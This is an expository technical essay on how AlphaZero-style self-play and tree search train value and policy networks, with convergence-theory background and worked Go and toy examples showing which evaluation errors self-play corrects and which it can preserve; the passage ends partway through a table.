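# Which value errors AlphaZero-style training corrects and which it reinforces

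## How search results become training targets

AlphaZero is a program that DeepMind presented in 2017. Starting from the rules alone, it learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it then beat a champion program in each. AlphaZero-style training runs in rounds. In each round, a neural network guides a tree search, the search picks the moves in games of self-play, and the data from those games train the next version of the network. Several later Go programs, including the open-source KataGo, use the same method.

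This cycle uses no human games or outside opponents. The rules determine who won a finished game, but every move in it comes from a player facing a copy of itself. Some errors in judging positions disappear quickly under these conditions, but others could last because the copy makes the same errors and so fails to exploit them. Whether an error persists depends on what enters the training data.

Much of the evidence comes from Go, a game in which Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty crossings next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent occupies the last one, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores a point for every crossing it occupies or surrounds, and White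 adds a bonus for moving second, typically 7.5 points. The higher total wins.

### The network and the search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced the method in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. Later that year Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended it to AlphaZero. Both programs use a single network with two outputs:

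$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position and $\theta$ is the set of the network's adjustable parameters. The first output, $\mathbf{p}$, gives each move $a$ a probability $p_a$. The second, $v$, is a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that predicts the result for the player to move. People usually speak of a policy network and a value network, although in AlphaZero the two share most of their layers.

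Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of future positions one visit at a time. A visit starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At every position on the way it takes the move $a$ with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}\;c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)$$

- $Q(s,a)$ is the average value that earlier visits found after move $a$, from the point of view of the player choosing.
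- $P(s,a)$ is the prior, the probability that the policy network gave the move.
- $N(s,a)$ counts the visits that took move $a$, and $N(s)$ counts the visits over all moves from that position.
- $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets.

So the search tends to visit a move if its average value is high, or if the network gives it a high prior and it has had few visits so far. When the search reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position once. Its $\mathbf{p}$ provides the priors for the moves from there, and the search includes its $v$ in the average $Q$ of every move on the path to that position. If the game has ended at that position, the value comes from the rules instead of the network.

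The network's first evaluation of a move can determine whether the search explores it further. The numbers in this example are invented, except for $c_{\text{puct}} = 1.1$, which is KataGo's setting. After 100 visits, move A has a prior of 0.70, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its score is 0.10 + 0.095, or about 0.195. Move B has a prior of 0.02 and no visits. In AlphaGo Zero an unvisited move starts with an average of zero, so B scores 0.22 and gets the next visit. Suppose the network rates the position after B at −0.5. B's score falls to about −0.39, and if A's average holds steady, the search will not try B again until it has made roughly 3,000 visits. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 per move in training and AlphaZero 800, so the search would end with a single visit to B even if B was the winning move. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, reports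 that in informal tests a good move could stay undiscovered because the network's initial evaluation of it was negative.

When the search ends, the program turns the visit counts at the current position into a probability for each move:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$$

The program scales these numbers so that they add up to 1 over all the moves. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the probabilities favour the most-visited move. At $\tau = 1$, each move's probability is its share of the visits, so a move with 600 of 800 visits gets 0.75. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability of the most-visited move approaches 1. The program uses these probabilities to choose its move in the game and also as the policy target, the label from which the policy network learns.

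### From a finished game to an update

The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends. To keep the games varied, AlphaGo Zero chose each of the first 30 moves at random, with probability proportional to its share of visits, and then played the most-visited move for the rest of the game. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter, to give unlikely moves a chance of a visit.

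At the end comes the scoring. Human players usually agree which groups are beyond rescue and take them off the board without playing out the capture. AlphaGo Zero instead used the Tromp-Taylor rules in training, a fixed procedure that makes no such allowance: a group that is still on the board counts as alive. The result is the number $z$, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in games that allow it, 0 for a draw. The program goes back through the game and stores one record per position,

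$$(s_t, \boldsymbol{\pi}_t, z_t)$$

with the position at move $t$, the search probabilities there, and the final result as seen by the player whose turn it was. A game of 200 moves yields 200 different policy targets and one result, copied 200 times with alternating sign.

To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned when its search value fell below a threshold, so the program's own estimate, rather than the final score, decided the result of those games. Silver and colleagues limited mistaken resignations by turning resignation off in 10% of games and adjusting the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a game the program could have won. But the same program played both sides of those test games, so a win that neither side could find would not have been counted as a false resignation.

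Training then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs lie from the stored labels:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared value error. If the network predicted 0.8, the error is 0.04 if the player won and 3.24 if the player lost. The second term, $-\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$, is the cross-entropy between the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the network's own probabilities $\mathbf{p}$. For a given $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, it is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The third term penalises large parameters, with a small constant $c$ (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero), to keep the network from memorising its data.

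AlphaGo Zero produced games in batches of 25,000 and trained on positions from the latest 500,000 games, so the data mixed the play of several recent networks. A new network took over self-play only after winning more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best network. AlphaZero dropped that test and updated one network continuously. The test would have given little protection against shared misjudgments anyway, because the two networks playing each other were closely related.

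### Results train the value, search trains the policy

The loss trains the policy network towards the moves that the search visited most, and the value network towards $z$, the outcome of the game. The search's own estimate of the position does not appear in the loss, so search can change what the value network learns only by changing the moves played and therefore the result.

Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, point out that a whole game of searching produces a single noisy value label, and that the shortage of independent labels can slow value training. Wu makes the same complaint. If a player in a winning position blunders forty moves later and loses, the position is still labeled a loss.

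The alternative is to train $v$ towards a search-value target instead of $z$. This target is the value the search has already computed for the position by combining many network evaluations. Each position gets its own label, which a blunder forty moves later does not affect. This is a form of bootstrapping, which means training an estimate on labels that come partly from earlier estimates.

The difference between outcome targets and search-value targets matters most for an error that does not affect the choice of move. Suppose the network overrates Black by 0.5 in every position with a certain pattern of stones. If every option contains the pattern, the error doesn't change the ranking of moves, so play stays the same. Black's results are worse than predicted, and training on outcomes lowers the value. But a search value is an average over positions that nearly all contain the pattern, so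 it is also about 0.5 too high. Training on it preserves the error unless the search reaches finished games, which are scored by the rules instead of the network. Experiments that swap one target for the other could measure how much this matters in practice.

Programs learned from search long before AlphaZero. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine play to beat the person who wrote it. Samuel's program adjusted its evaluation of a position towards the value that a search returned after each side had made one move. One weakness of this design, according to *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* (Veness, Silver and colleagues, 2009), is that Samuel tied the evaluation to the advantage in pieces rather than to who won. Further play could not fix errors that came from that choice.

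KnightCap, a 1990s chess program, also trained on search values from the following turn, and it could not learn effectively from self-play. It needed human opponents of about its own strength and human estimates of piece values. Its developers also had to discard examples in which the opponent had blundered, because a search that starts after a blunder gives a misleading value for the position before it.

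Veness and colleagues took the label from a search of the current position itself. In the simpler of their two methods, RootStrap, the program reduces

$$\left(V^{D}(s) - H_\theta(s)\right)^2$$

where $H_\theta(s)$ is the direct evaluation of position $s$ and $V^{D}(s)$ is the value of the same position after a search $D$ moves deep. The other method, TreeStrap, applies the correction to every position in the search tree as well as the one on the board. The authors started their chess program, Meep, from small random weights and let it learn from self-play. On the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about three games in four, they set the untrained program at 250. KnightCap's method reached 1,068, RootStrap 1,362 and the best version of TreeStrap 2,157.

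Bootstrapping from search can work very well, even from a random start. But the version of Meep that Veness and colleagues trained only by self-play was roughly 150 Elo weaker in online play than the version they trained against Shredder, a commercial program of grandmaster strength. They did not investigate why. Shredder may have exploited mistakes that Meep never exploited when playing itself, or it may have led the games into more instructive positions.

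Search values are still used as training targets in the AlphaZero family. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, has a variant called Reanalyze that searches old positions again with the latest network. According to Trudeau and Bowling, the new search supplies both the policy label and the value label.

### How the loop corrects errors

The case for AlphaZero-style training is strong, partly because search adds so much to the network's play. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's final network at 3,055 Elo when it played its highest-probability move without search, and at 5,185 with search. The search finds a great deal that the network misses, so a network that learns to copy the visit shares starts the next round stronger. Veness and colleagues describe the ideal case. If an evaluation could fully absorb the result of a search $D$ moves deep, then a search $k$ moves deep with the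 new evaluation would be worth a search $k + D$ moves deep with the old one.

The value network learns from game results. Suppose the search can find a five-move capture that the network misses. The program plays the capture, the capturing side wins, and the value network learns to rate the position before the capture correctly. In the next round, a search that starts several moves earlier only has to reach that position and doesn't have to work out the capture. Correct values spread backwards in this way from the end of the game, where the rules guarantee that they are correct.

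AlphaGo Zero's training record fits this picture. After three hours the program captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. After ten hours it preferred a corner move that "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" calls weak, and it later dropped the move for better ones. Its value network predicted the results of professional human games with a mean squared error of 0.177, against 0.207 for a network of the same design that had learned from human games. It had evidently learned more than the habits of its own play, at least for the kinds of position that professionals reach. The program learned ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, surprisingly late, although human beginners learn them early.

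Silver and colleagues also argue in the AlphaZero paper that MCTS averages over many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel. Traditional chess programs instead pass the single best line up the tree, so one badly wrong evaluation can decide the move. The argument is good when errors differ from position to position. But if the network misjudges the same group in every position of the tree, averaging does not remove the error.

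### True value and value of play

A position's true value is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. Its value of play is the average result when the current program plays both sides. Outcome targets measure the value of play, and Trudeau and Bowling define the network's $v$ the same way, as an estimate of the expected result under AlphaZero's current policy. The two values are close when the program plays well, but they differ when neither side can find something important on the board.

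In a late-game Go position with Black to move, White has a group of 13 stones at the side of the board, surrounded by safe Black stones. The group's only liberties are the five empty points it encloses, and one of these points decides whether it survives. If White plays there, the space splits into two pockets, and Black can never capture the group because Black would have to fill the last point of both pockets in a single move. If Black plays there first, White can no longer make two pockets, and Black can eventually fill the liberties and capture all 13 stones. The capture takes many moves, and White removes some Black stones along the way, so Black's first move looks like a wasted stone.

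If the group survives, White wins by 8.5 points. If Black captures it, 18 points of the board go from White to Black, and Black wins by 27.5. With perfect play Black wins, so the true value for Black is +1.

Suppose the policy network gives the key point a tiny prior, and the value network rates the position after Black plays there as lost for Black. The search visits that move once or twice, then explores others. White's search uses the same network and finds no threat, so White adds no defence. The players settle the last borders and both pass, with White's 13 stones still on the board. The score is correct for the game that took place, and every position is stored as a loss for Black, as if the group were safe. KataGo also trains on the final owner of each point, a finer label that Wu added so that the network could learn which region decided a game. Here that label assigns all 18 points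 to White.

The capturing sequence would refute the network's evaluation, but nobody plays it, so the data falsely confirm the evaluation. Strong Go programs have made this kind of mistake with groups that close into a large ring.

The value term of the loss shows how firmly the training can hold on to such an error. For a fixed position, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z-v)^2\big] = \big(v_{\text{play}} - v\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(z)$$

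The variance of the results does not depend on the network's prediction, so the best $v$ is exactly the value of play. The true value does not appear in the formula. If random exploration leads Black to find the capture in 2 games out of 100, the value of play for Black is 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. A network that outputs −0.96 has an average squared error of about 0.08, the lowest possible. A network that output the true value of +1 would have an average squared error of 3.92, fifty times as much, and the next update would push it back towards −0.96. That push weakens only when Black finds the capture often enough to shift the average.

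## What convergence proofs guarantee and what they assume

The error in the 13-stone position lasts because the network learns from games in which nobody plays the capture. Value iteration, a much older method for solving games, removes every error of this kind. It keeps a table with one value per position and recomputes the whole table in each round. With all values given from Black's point of view, the update is

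$$V_{k+1}(s)=\begin{cases}\max_a V_k(f(s,a)) & \text{if Black is to move}\\ \min_a V_k(f(s,a)) & \text{if White is to move}\end{cases}$$

where $V_k$ is the table after $k$ rounds and $f(s,a)$ is the position after move $a$. Finished games always keep the value that the rules give them. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, state the guarantee: if no game lasts more than $h$ moves, every value is exact after at most $h$ rounds.

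A three-move game shows why. In position A, Black can either take an immediate draw or sacrifice a piece, which leads to B. White then chooses between C and D, and Black makes the last move. At C one of Black's moves wins and the other loses, while at D one wins and the other draws. With perfect play, Black wins from all four positions.

Suppose the table starts with one mistake, listing C as lost for Black. B then starts at −1, because White would answer the sacrifice by going to C, and A starts at 0, because Black does better to take the draw.

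| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Round 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Round 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Round 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Round 1 corrects C, because both moves there end the game and the rules determine the results. B stays at −1 for one more round, since its update used the old value of C. Round 2 corrects B and round 3 corrects A, after which Black prefers the sacrifice.

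The general proof works the same way. After one round, the table has the correct value for every position with one move left, whatever it held before. After two rounds, it has the correct value for every position with at most two moves left, and so on back to the start of the game. The maximum at C includes the winning move even though the table rates C as lost and Black would never choose to go there, so a wrong value cannot persist just because it keeps players away from a position.

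### Policy iteration

AlphaZero-style training looks more like policy iteration, which alternates two steps. The evaluation step computes the value of every position under the current policy. The improvement step then changes the policy's move at every position to the one with the best result according to those values.

In the three-move game, suppose Black starts with a policy that takes the draw at A, picks the losing move at C and wins at D, while White answers the sacrifice with C. Evaluating this policy gives the starting row of the table. The first improvement switches Black to the winning move at C. The second evaluation follows the line from B through C to Black's win, which raises the values of both B and C to +1, and the second improvement makes Black sacrifice at A. Policy iteration needs two improvements, compared with three rounds of value iteration, because each evaluation plays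 the game to the end and assigns the result to every position along the way. In the worst case, perfect play still extends back only one move per improvement, so after $k$ improvements it is guaranteed only where at most $k$ moves remain.

The second evaluation covered B although the current policy never goes there. Self-play from A would have recorded a string of draws.

Much of the theory concerns a wider class, zero-sum Markov games, which can go on forever and can involve chance or simultaneous moves. To keep the total reward finite, theorists multiply a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Convergence is harder to guarantee in these games. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*, note that the simple version of policy iteration, which evaluates both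 players' current policies together and then improves both, need not converge. An older method by Hoffman and Karp does converge, but in every round it has to solve a full one-player problem to find the best response to a fixed opponent.

Winnicki and Srikant prove that the simple version converges exponentially fast in all discounted zero-sum Markov games if the improvement step uses lookahead, which is encouraging for self-play with search. But the remaining error falls to zero only if the program stores values exactly. Winnicki and Srikant also cite earlier work showing that approximating lookahead with MCTS takes exponential computation in problems without special structure.

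### What a large game rules out

These proofs assume that the program updates every position, compares every legal move and stores every value exactly. AlphaZero-style training does none of this in a large game.

Connect Four has about $10^{12}$ positions, according to Boige and colleagues, and Hex on a 7-by-7 board has about $10^{22}$. AlphaGo Zero trained on its latest 500,000 games. At 200 moves per game, those contain 100 million positions, a ten-thousandth of the number in Connect Four, and Go has vastly more positions than Connect Four. AlphaGo Zero's search could not compare moves exhaustively either, because an empty 19-by-19 board allows 361 × 360 = 129,960 two-move sequences and each search made 1,600 visits.

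How values are stored matters because changing one table entry doesn't affect the others, whereas changing a network's parameters changes its output for many positions at once. This lets a network evaluate positions it has never seen, but it also means that training on thousands of games in which ringed groups survive can lower its value for the one position in which such a group is about to die.

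Boige and colleagues replace the table with a network and the full sweep with positions from self-play. They note that this method improves values only on the kinds of position in its training data. Narrow sampling can miss important positions, but with broad sampling most of the training is on irrelevant ones.

### Error bounds for approximate methods

A second body of theory accepts errors in both steps and asks how much damage they can do. Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues (2012), in *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration*, analyse a method that follows the current policy for $m$ moves and then uses the old value estimate for the rest of the game. With $m = 1$ this is value iteration, and with unlimited $m$ it is policy iteration. For the whole family, the long-run loss satisfies

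$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\lVert v_* - v_{\pi_k}\rVert_\infty \le \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon + \epsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The left side is the most that the policy of round $k$ falls short of perfect play at any position. On the right, $\epsilon$ is the largest error that any evaluation step makes at any position. The improvement error $\epsilon'$ is the most that a chosen move can fall short of the best move, as judged by the current values. The denominator reflects how errors accumulate over later moves and rounds.

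With $\gamma = 0.9$, an evaluation error of 0.01 and no improvement error, the bound is 1.8. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 198. Values in Go run from −1 to +1, so no policy can fall short of optimal by more than 2, and a bound of 198 is uninformative. AlphaZero does not discount the result of a game, so $\gamma = 1$ and the bound's denominator is zero.

Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015) point out in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* that the error-bound analysis still works without a discount if the game must end whatever the players do. When no game lasts more than $h$ moves and the improvement step is exact, the same sums come to at most $h(h-1)\epsilon$. For 200 moves and an evaluation error of 0.01, that is 398, which is finite but no more useful.

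The main result of Perolat and colleagues is that the discounted bound holds unchanged for two-player zero-sum games. Their evaluation step fixes one player's strategy and computes its value against the opponent's best counter-strategy, whereas AlphaZero has a strategy play against itself. In the 13-stone position, White's strategy leaves the group undefended. The best counter-strategy captures it, so an exact evaluation would give −1 for White, but the self-play games give about +0.96. Self-play therefore approximates the theorem's evaluation step with an error of nearly 2 at this position, about the largest possible.

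A large error at a single position makes these bounds loose, because $\epsilon$ is the maximum error over all positions. Training instead reduces an average error over the positions in the data. Scherrer and colleagues also prove bounds for average errors, but these include an extra factor called the concentrability coefficient. It compares how often a sequence of policies could reach a position with how often that position appears in the training distribution, and it covers every possible policy, including ones the program has never played.

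Suppose a position makes up one training record in a million, and an opponent can steer every game into it. An error of 2 there adds only two millionths to the average training error, but the ratio in the coefficient is a million. If the position has no chance of appearing in the data, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. The theory therefore gives no assurance against an opponent who looks for positions that self-play avoids.

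### Deep search combined with the usual backup

The bound above assumes an improvement step that looks one move ahead, but AlphaZero searches much deeper. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) shows that deeper search can make an update worse if the program uses the search only to choose moves.

Their argument relies on the idea of a contraction. An update $F$ is a contraction with factor $c < 1$ if, for any two tables of values $v$ and $w$,

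$$\lVert F(v) - F(w)\rVert_\infty \le c\,\lVert v - w\rVert_\infty$$

so that the largest difference between the tables shrinks by at least the factor $c$. If $w$ holds the true values and $F$ leaves them unchanged, each application shrinks the largest error. With $c = 0.9$, an error of 1 falls below 0.01 after 44 applications. Discounted value iteration is a contraction with factor $\gamma$, and *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) gives the same property for two-player games. Looking $h$ moves ahead applies the update $h$ times, for a factor of $\gamma^h$.

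Write $T$ for one step of value iteration and $T^{\pi}$ for one step of following the policy $\pi$. Efroni and colleagues study one-player problems in which the program chooses $\pi$ by an exact search of depth $h$, follows it for $m$ steps and adds the old value of the position it has reached:

$$v_{k+1} = (T^{\pi})^m\, v_k$$

The largest error after this update is provably at most $\gamma^m + \gamma^h$ times the largest error before it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $m = 3$ and $h = 5$, that factor is 1.32, so the error may grow.

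The error does grow in the four-state counterexample, which uses $\gamma = 0.9$, $h = 2$ and $m = 1$. From the starting state $s_0$, the action "up" earns 1 per step forever, for a discounted total of 10. The action "right" earns 1.9 once and leads to $s_1$, where the player can stay or move on to $s_2$, earning nothing more either way. The true values are therefore 10 for $s_0$ and 0 for $s_1$. The program estimates 0 for every state except $s_1$, which it estimates at −10, so its largest error is 10.

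A two-step search from $s_0$ gives "up" a value of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. It gives "right" the same value, because the player can continue from $s_1$ to $s_2$, whose estimated value is 0. Since the two actions tie, the program may pick "right". The backup then uses the old estimate of $s_1$ and sets the new value of $s_0$ to 1.9 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.1. The true value is 10, so the largest error has grown from 10 to 17.1, a factor of exactly 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71.

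The search had already worked out that $s_1$ is worth 0, and the update threw that away. The repair is to keep it:

$$v_{k+1} = (T^{\pi})^m\, T^{h-1} v_k$$

Here the program adds the searched value of the position it has reached, instead of the old estimate. In the example the new value of $s_0$ is 1.9, and the largest error falls to 8.1, or 0.81 times what it was. Efroni and colleagues prove a factor of $\gamma^h$ for this update for every $m$, on the condition that following $\pi$ for one step does not lower the searched values. Their general convergence theorem drops the condition and allows for errors:

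$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\lVert v_* - v_{\pi_k}\rVert_\infty \le \frac{2\gamma^h\epsilon + \delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^h)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is again the evaluation error and $\delta$ is the error of the search. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a perfect search 10 moves deep, the bound is 0.11, compared with 1.8 from the standard formula.

A method may still converge even if it is not a contraction, as Efroni and colleagues acknowledge. On small grid worlds with $\gamma = 0.97$ and no noise, the unrepaired method converged, though it sometimes needed about ten times as many simulator calls. Scherrer and colleagues had already proved that modified policy iteration is not a contraction in any norm when $m > 1$, because a tiny change in the values can change the policy. Their error bound still holds for it.

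### How far this applies to AlphaZero

Efroni and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero could be improved because it does not train on the values its search computes, but their counterexample only weakly supports this. AlphaGo Zero trains on the result of the whole game, which corresponds to setting $m$ to the length of the game, so the label contains no old estimate for the search to improve. As $m$ grows, $\gamma^m$ approaches zero and the difference between the repaired and unrepaired methods disappears. The gap between them also narrowed in the grid-world experiments. The problem affects programs that search deeply but bootstrap after a few moves. KnightCap's developers compared the two kinds of backup in the 1990s and got better results with the value from the search.

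The repair also loses its force without a discount. If every estimate is too high by the same amount $c$, one step of value iteration gives

$$T(v + c) = T v + \gamma c$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a search 10 moves deep reduces the shared error to about a third. AlphaZero uses $\gamma = 1$, so a search of any depth leaves the error unchanged unless some lines reach the end of the game.

Fitting a function instead of filling in a table brings a further danger, and Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much lookahead it takes to contain it. They consider one-player problems and linear value functions, in which each position has a fixed list of features and the program learns one weight per feature. The values stay under control if

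$$m + H - 1 > \frac{\log \delta_{FV}}{\log(1/\gamma)}$$

where $H$ is the search depth and $\delta_{FV}$ measures how much the fitting step can magnify an error.

The paper also gives an example with two states and a single weight $\theta$, in which the program must value the first state at $\theta$ and the second at $2\theta$. Under the chosen policy both states lead to the second, so both labels contain $\gamma^m \cdot 2\theta$. The least-squares fit to these labels makes the new weight at least $\tfrac{6}{5}\gamma^m\theta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $m = 1$, the weight grows by at least 8% per round without limit, although the true values are finite. Here $\delta_{FV}$ is 6/5, and the condition requires $m + H - 1$ to be at least 2. The required minimum rises to 19 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 183 at $\gamma = 0.999$, and it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

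AlphaZero's values cannot grow without bound like this, because its labels are game results between −1 and +1. Winnicki and colleagues suggest their analysis may help explain why neural networks and tree search work well together, but say the connection needs more work.

Their error bound has the same form as that of Efroni and colleagues. Deeper lookahead shrinks the fitting and evaluation errors exponentially, but it does not shrink the error of the search itself. The search error matters most for the 13-stone group. An exact search deep enough to reach the capture would find Black's winning move at once, whatever the value network predicted. A search that visits the key point only once or twice can have an error $\delta$ of 2, the full difference between a win and a loss.

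## How self-play data can hide an error: a worked model

*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) shows that a widely used family of learning methods can lack what it calls corrective feedback. With this feedback, a program that overrates a position will head for it, lose from there and learn from the loss, so errors like the one in the 13-stone position should not last.

The simplest case is a bandit, a problem with a single choice and an immediate reward. Suppose option A gives an average reward of 0.6 but the program estimates it at 0.9, while option B gives an average of 0.7 and the program estimates it correctly. Because the program overestimates A, it keeps choosing A, and the rewards it receives lower its estimate until B looks better.

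This works only for overrated options. If the program correctly estimates A at 0.6 but underestimates B at 0.5, it keeps choosing A and gets no data showing that B is better unless it occasionally chooses B at random.

Problems with several steps add a difficulty. Kumar and colleagues study methods such as Q-learning, which learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. The training label is the immediate reward plus the best value that the current estimates give in the next state $s'$:

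$$y = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

If the values at $s'$ are wrong, the label for $s$ can be wrong too, and visiting $s$ more often only makes the program fit the wrong label more closely. The error has to be corrected at $s'$ or at later positions, which the program may rarely visit.

### A tree with seven states

The example in *DisCor* is a tree with a root state, two states below it and four leaves. The program goes left or right at each state, and the episode ends with a reward at a leaf. Only the leaves get their labels directly from the reward. But every episode passes through the root and reaches only one of the four leaves, so the most reliable labels are the rarest.

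With a table, this would only cause a delay. But the program in the example uses a function in which some states share parameters, so an update at the root also changes the value of certain leaves. Frequent updates towards wrong labels near the root can then make a correct leaf value wrong, and that wrong value goes into the next round of labels.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how slow learning can become. One leaf has a reward of 1, the other three have a reward of 0, and there is no discount, so the root is also worth 1. The root and the winning leaf share a single parameter, whose correct value is 1 for both. All estimates start at 0, and the data contain 100 visits to the root for each visit to the winning leaf.

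In the first round, the root's label is 0 and the leaf's label is 1, so the least-squares fit sets the shared parameter to 1/101, or about 0.01. In the next round, the state between the root and the leaf gets a label of 0.01 instead of 1. If the visit shares stay the same, the parameter takes about 140 rounds to reach 0.5. Training on the leaf first, then on the state between, and then on the root gives the right values in three rounds.

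Kumar and colleagues prove that, in trees with $H$ levels and one rewarded leaf, Q-learning on its own data needs a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as $\gamma^{-H}$, if it converges at all. This holds even when the function can represent the true values almost perfectly. AlphaZero does not discount, so $\gamma^{-H}$ is 1 at any depth and the bound is uninformative.

### Experiments with corrective feedback

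Kumar and colleagues used small grid worlds whose true values they could compute. They gave the learner every possible transition and varied only how much each one counted in training, so a lack of exploration could not explain the results. When the weights matched how often the current policy made each transition, the network's value error could fall quickly and then level off well above zero. The error fell smoothly when they used a table instead of a network, or when they weighted all transitions equally. The failure therefore required both a function that shares parameters across states and data concentrated on the transitions the current policy made most often.

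They also measured whether visiting a state reduced the error at that state. In a bandit with true rewards as labels, visits reduced the error until learning converged after about 25 rounds. With bootstrapped labels, the error tended to grow at the most-visited states for long stretches of training. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), by the same researchers, calls the finding somewhat counterintuitive, because a program that collects its own data can in principle test any action.

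In a five-state example, the only reward follows an action that the policy takes with probability 0.001, and the value function gives each action the same value in every state. A single update on the policy's own data raises the value error from 0.007177 to 0.007179. Weighting the transitions equally instead lowers it to 0.004776, and DisCor, the remedy that Kumar and colleagues propose, lowers it to 0.000506. The increase is tiny, but the other two results show how much the same transitions could have reduced the error.

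DisCor trains a second model, $\Delta$, to estimate how much error has built up in each value. It then gives each transition a weight

$$w(s,a) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\gamma\,\Delta(s',a')}{\tau}\right)$$

where $a'$ is the action that the policy takes in the next state and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights fall. A label that depends on a poorly known state counts for little until that state improves, so learning proceeds roughly from the leaves upwards.

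Adding DisCor to a standard method raised the success rate by half on a benchmark in which one program learns ten robot tasks. After 500,000 steps, the program had made progress on seven of the tasks, compared with three without DisCor. An older technique, which prioritizes transitions with the largest gap between label and prediction, did poorly on single robot tasks. Kumar and colleagues explain that a large gap may come from a bad label.

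These results are good evidence that a program's own data can be poor training data for a bootstrapped value function. However, none of the experiments involved self-play or tree search, and DisCor can only reweight transitions the program has already collected.

### One network for both players

AlphaZero mostly avoids the bootstrapping problem because its value labels are game results. But those results depend on how well the opponent played, and the opponent uses the same network. Unlike in a bandit, where the reward directly reveals an overrated option, self-play reveals an overrated move only if the opponent exploits it.

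Suppose White loses from position X if both sides play perfectly, so its true value for White is −1, but the network rates it at +0.9. Because the game is zero-sum, the network also rates X at −0.9 for Black, who is actually winning. White therefore overestimates X and Black underestimates it, and both act on the same error.

What happens next depends on which player can decide whether X arises. If White can, White plays into it. If Black's search then finds the refutation, White loses, X is recorded as a loss, and the error shrinks as it would in a bandit. Self-play probably removes many tactical errors this way, since a refutation is often much easier to find once the position is on the board. But if Black's search also misses the refutation, White wins and the data support the error.

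If Black can decide whether the game reaches X, Black avoids it, so X never enters the data. For Black, X is like option B in the bandit, a good choice that the program underrates and never tries.

Avoiding X can also distort the values of other positions. Suppose Black can prevent X by giving up territory elsewhere, and the network correctly rates the position after that concession at +0.3 for White. Black makes the concession and White wins 65% of the games, so the position before the concession gets an average label of +0.3 for White, although Black could have won it by allowing X.

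If White's search finds the refutation in advance, White avoids X, and training doesn't correct the network's evaluation of it. The uncorrected error does little harm as long as the search keeps finding the refutation.

### A numerical model of a hidden error

The model that follows is an illustration with invented numbers, not the result of an experiment. White wins from X unless Black plays the whole refutation, which happens in a share $q$ of the games that reach X. The average label for White is therefore

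$$(1-q)(+1) + q(-1) = 1 - 2q$$

If $q$ is 1%, the average is +0.98, and the network learns to output that value for a lost position. The average turns negative only when Black finds the refutation in more than half of the games.

Resignation can make this worse. AlphaGo Zero played 90% of its self-play games with resignation on. If Black's value at X is below the resignation threshold, Black resigns there in those games, so a refutation that would appear in 1% of completed games appears in only 0.1% of all games.

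Many refutations need several good moves in a row. If Black needs five and finds each with probability 0.2, then $q$ is $0.2^5$, or one game in 3,125. The next table shows how $q$ changes as Black improves.

| Chance of finding each move | Share of games with the full refutation | Average label for White |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | +0.999 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | +0.94 |
| 0.8 | 33% | +0.34 |
| 0.9 | 59% | −0.18 |
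| 0.99 | 95% | −0.90 |

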